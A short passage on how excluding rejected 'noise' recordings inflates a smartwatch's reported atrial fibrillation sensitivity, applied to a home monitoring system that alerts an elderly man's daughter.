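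Leaving out rejected inputs can also make a device look much better. *Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* describes a test in which the Withings watch detected 96.3% of atrial fibrillation cases (its sensitivity) when recordings labelled "noise" or "other" were excluded, and 77.0% when they were included.

The living-room system could have a similar problem if it withholds its label when the man lies on the floor, which he rarely does. His daughter gets no message if the app treats every rejection as missing data, but she may soon turn the app off if it calls her after every rejection.
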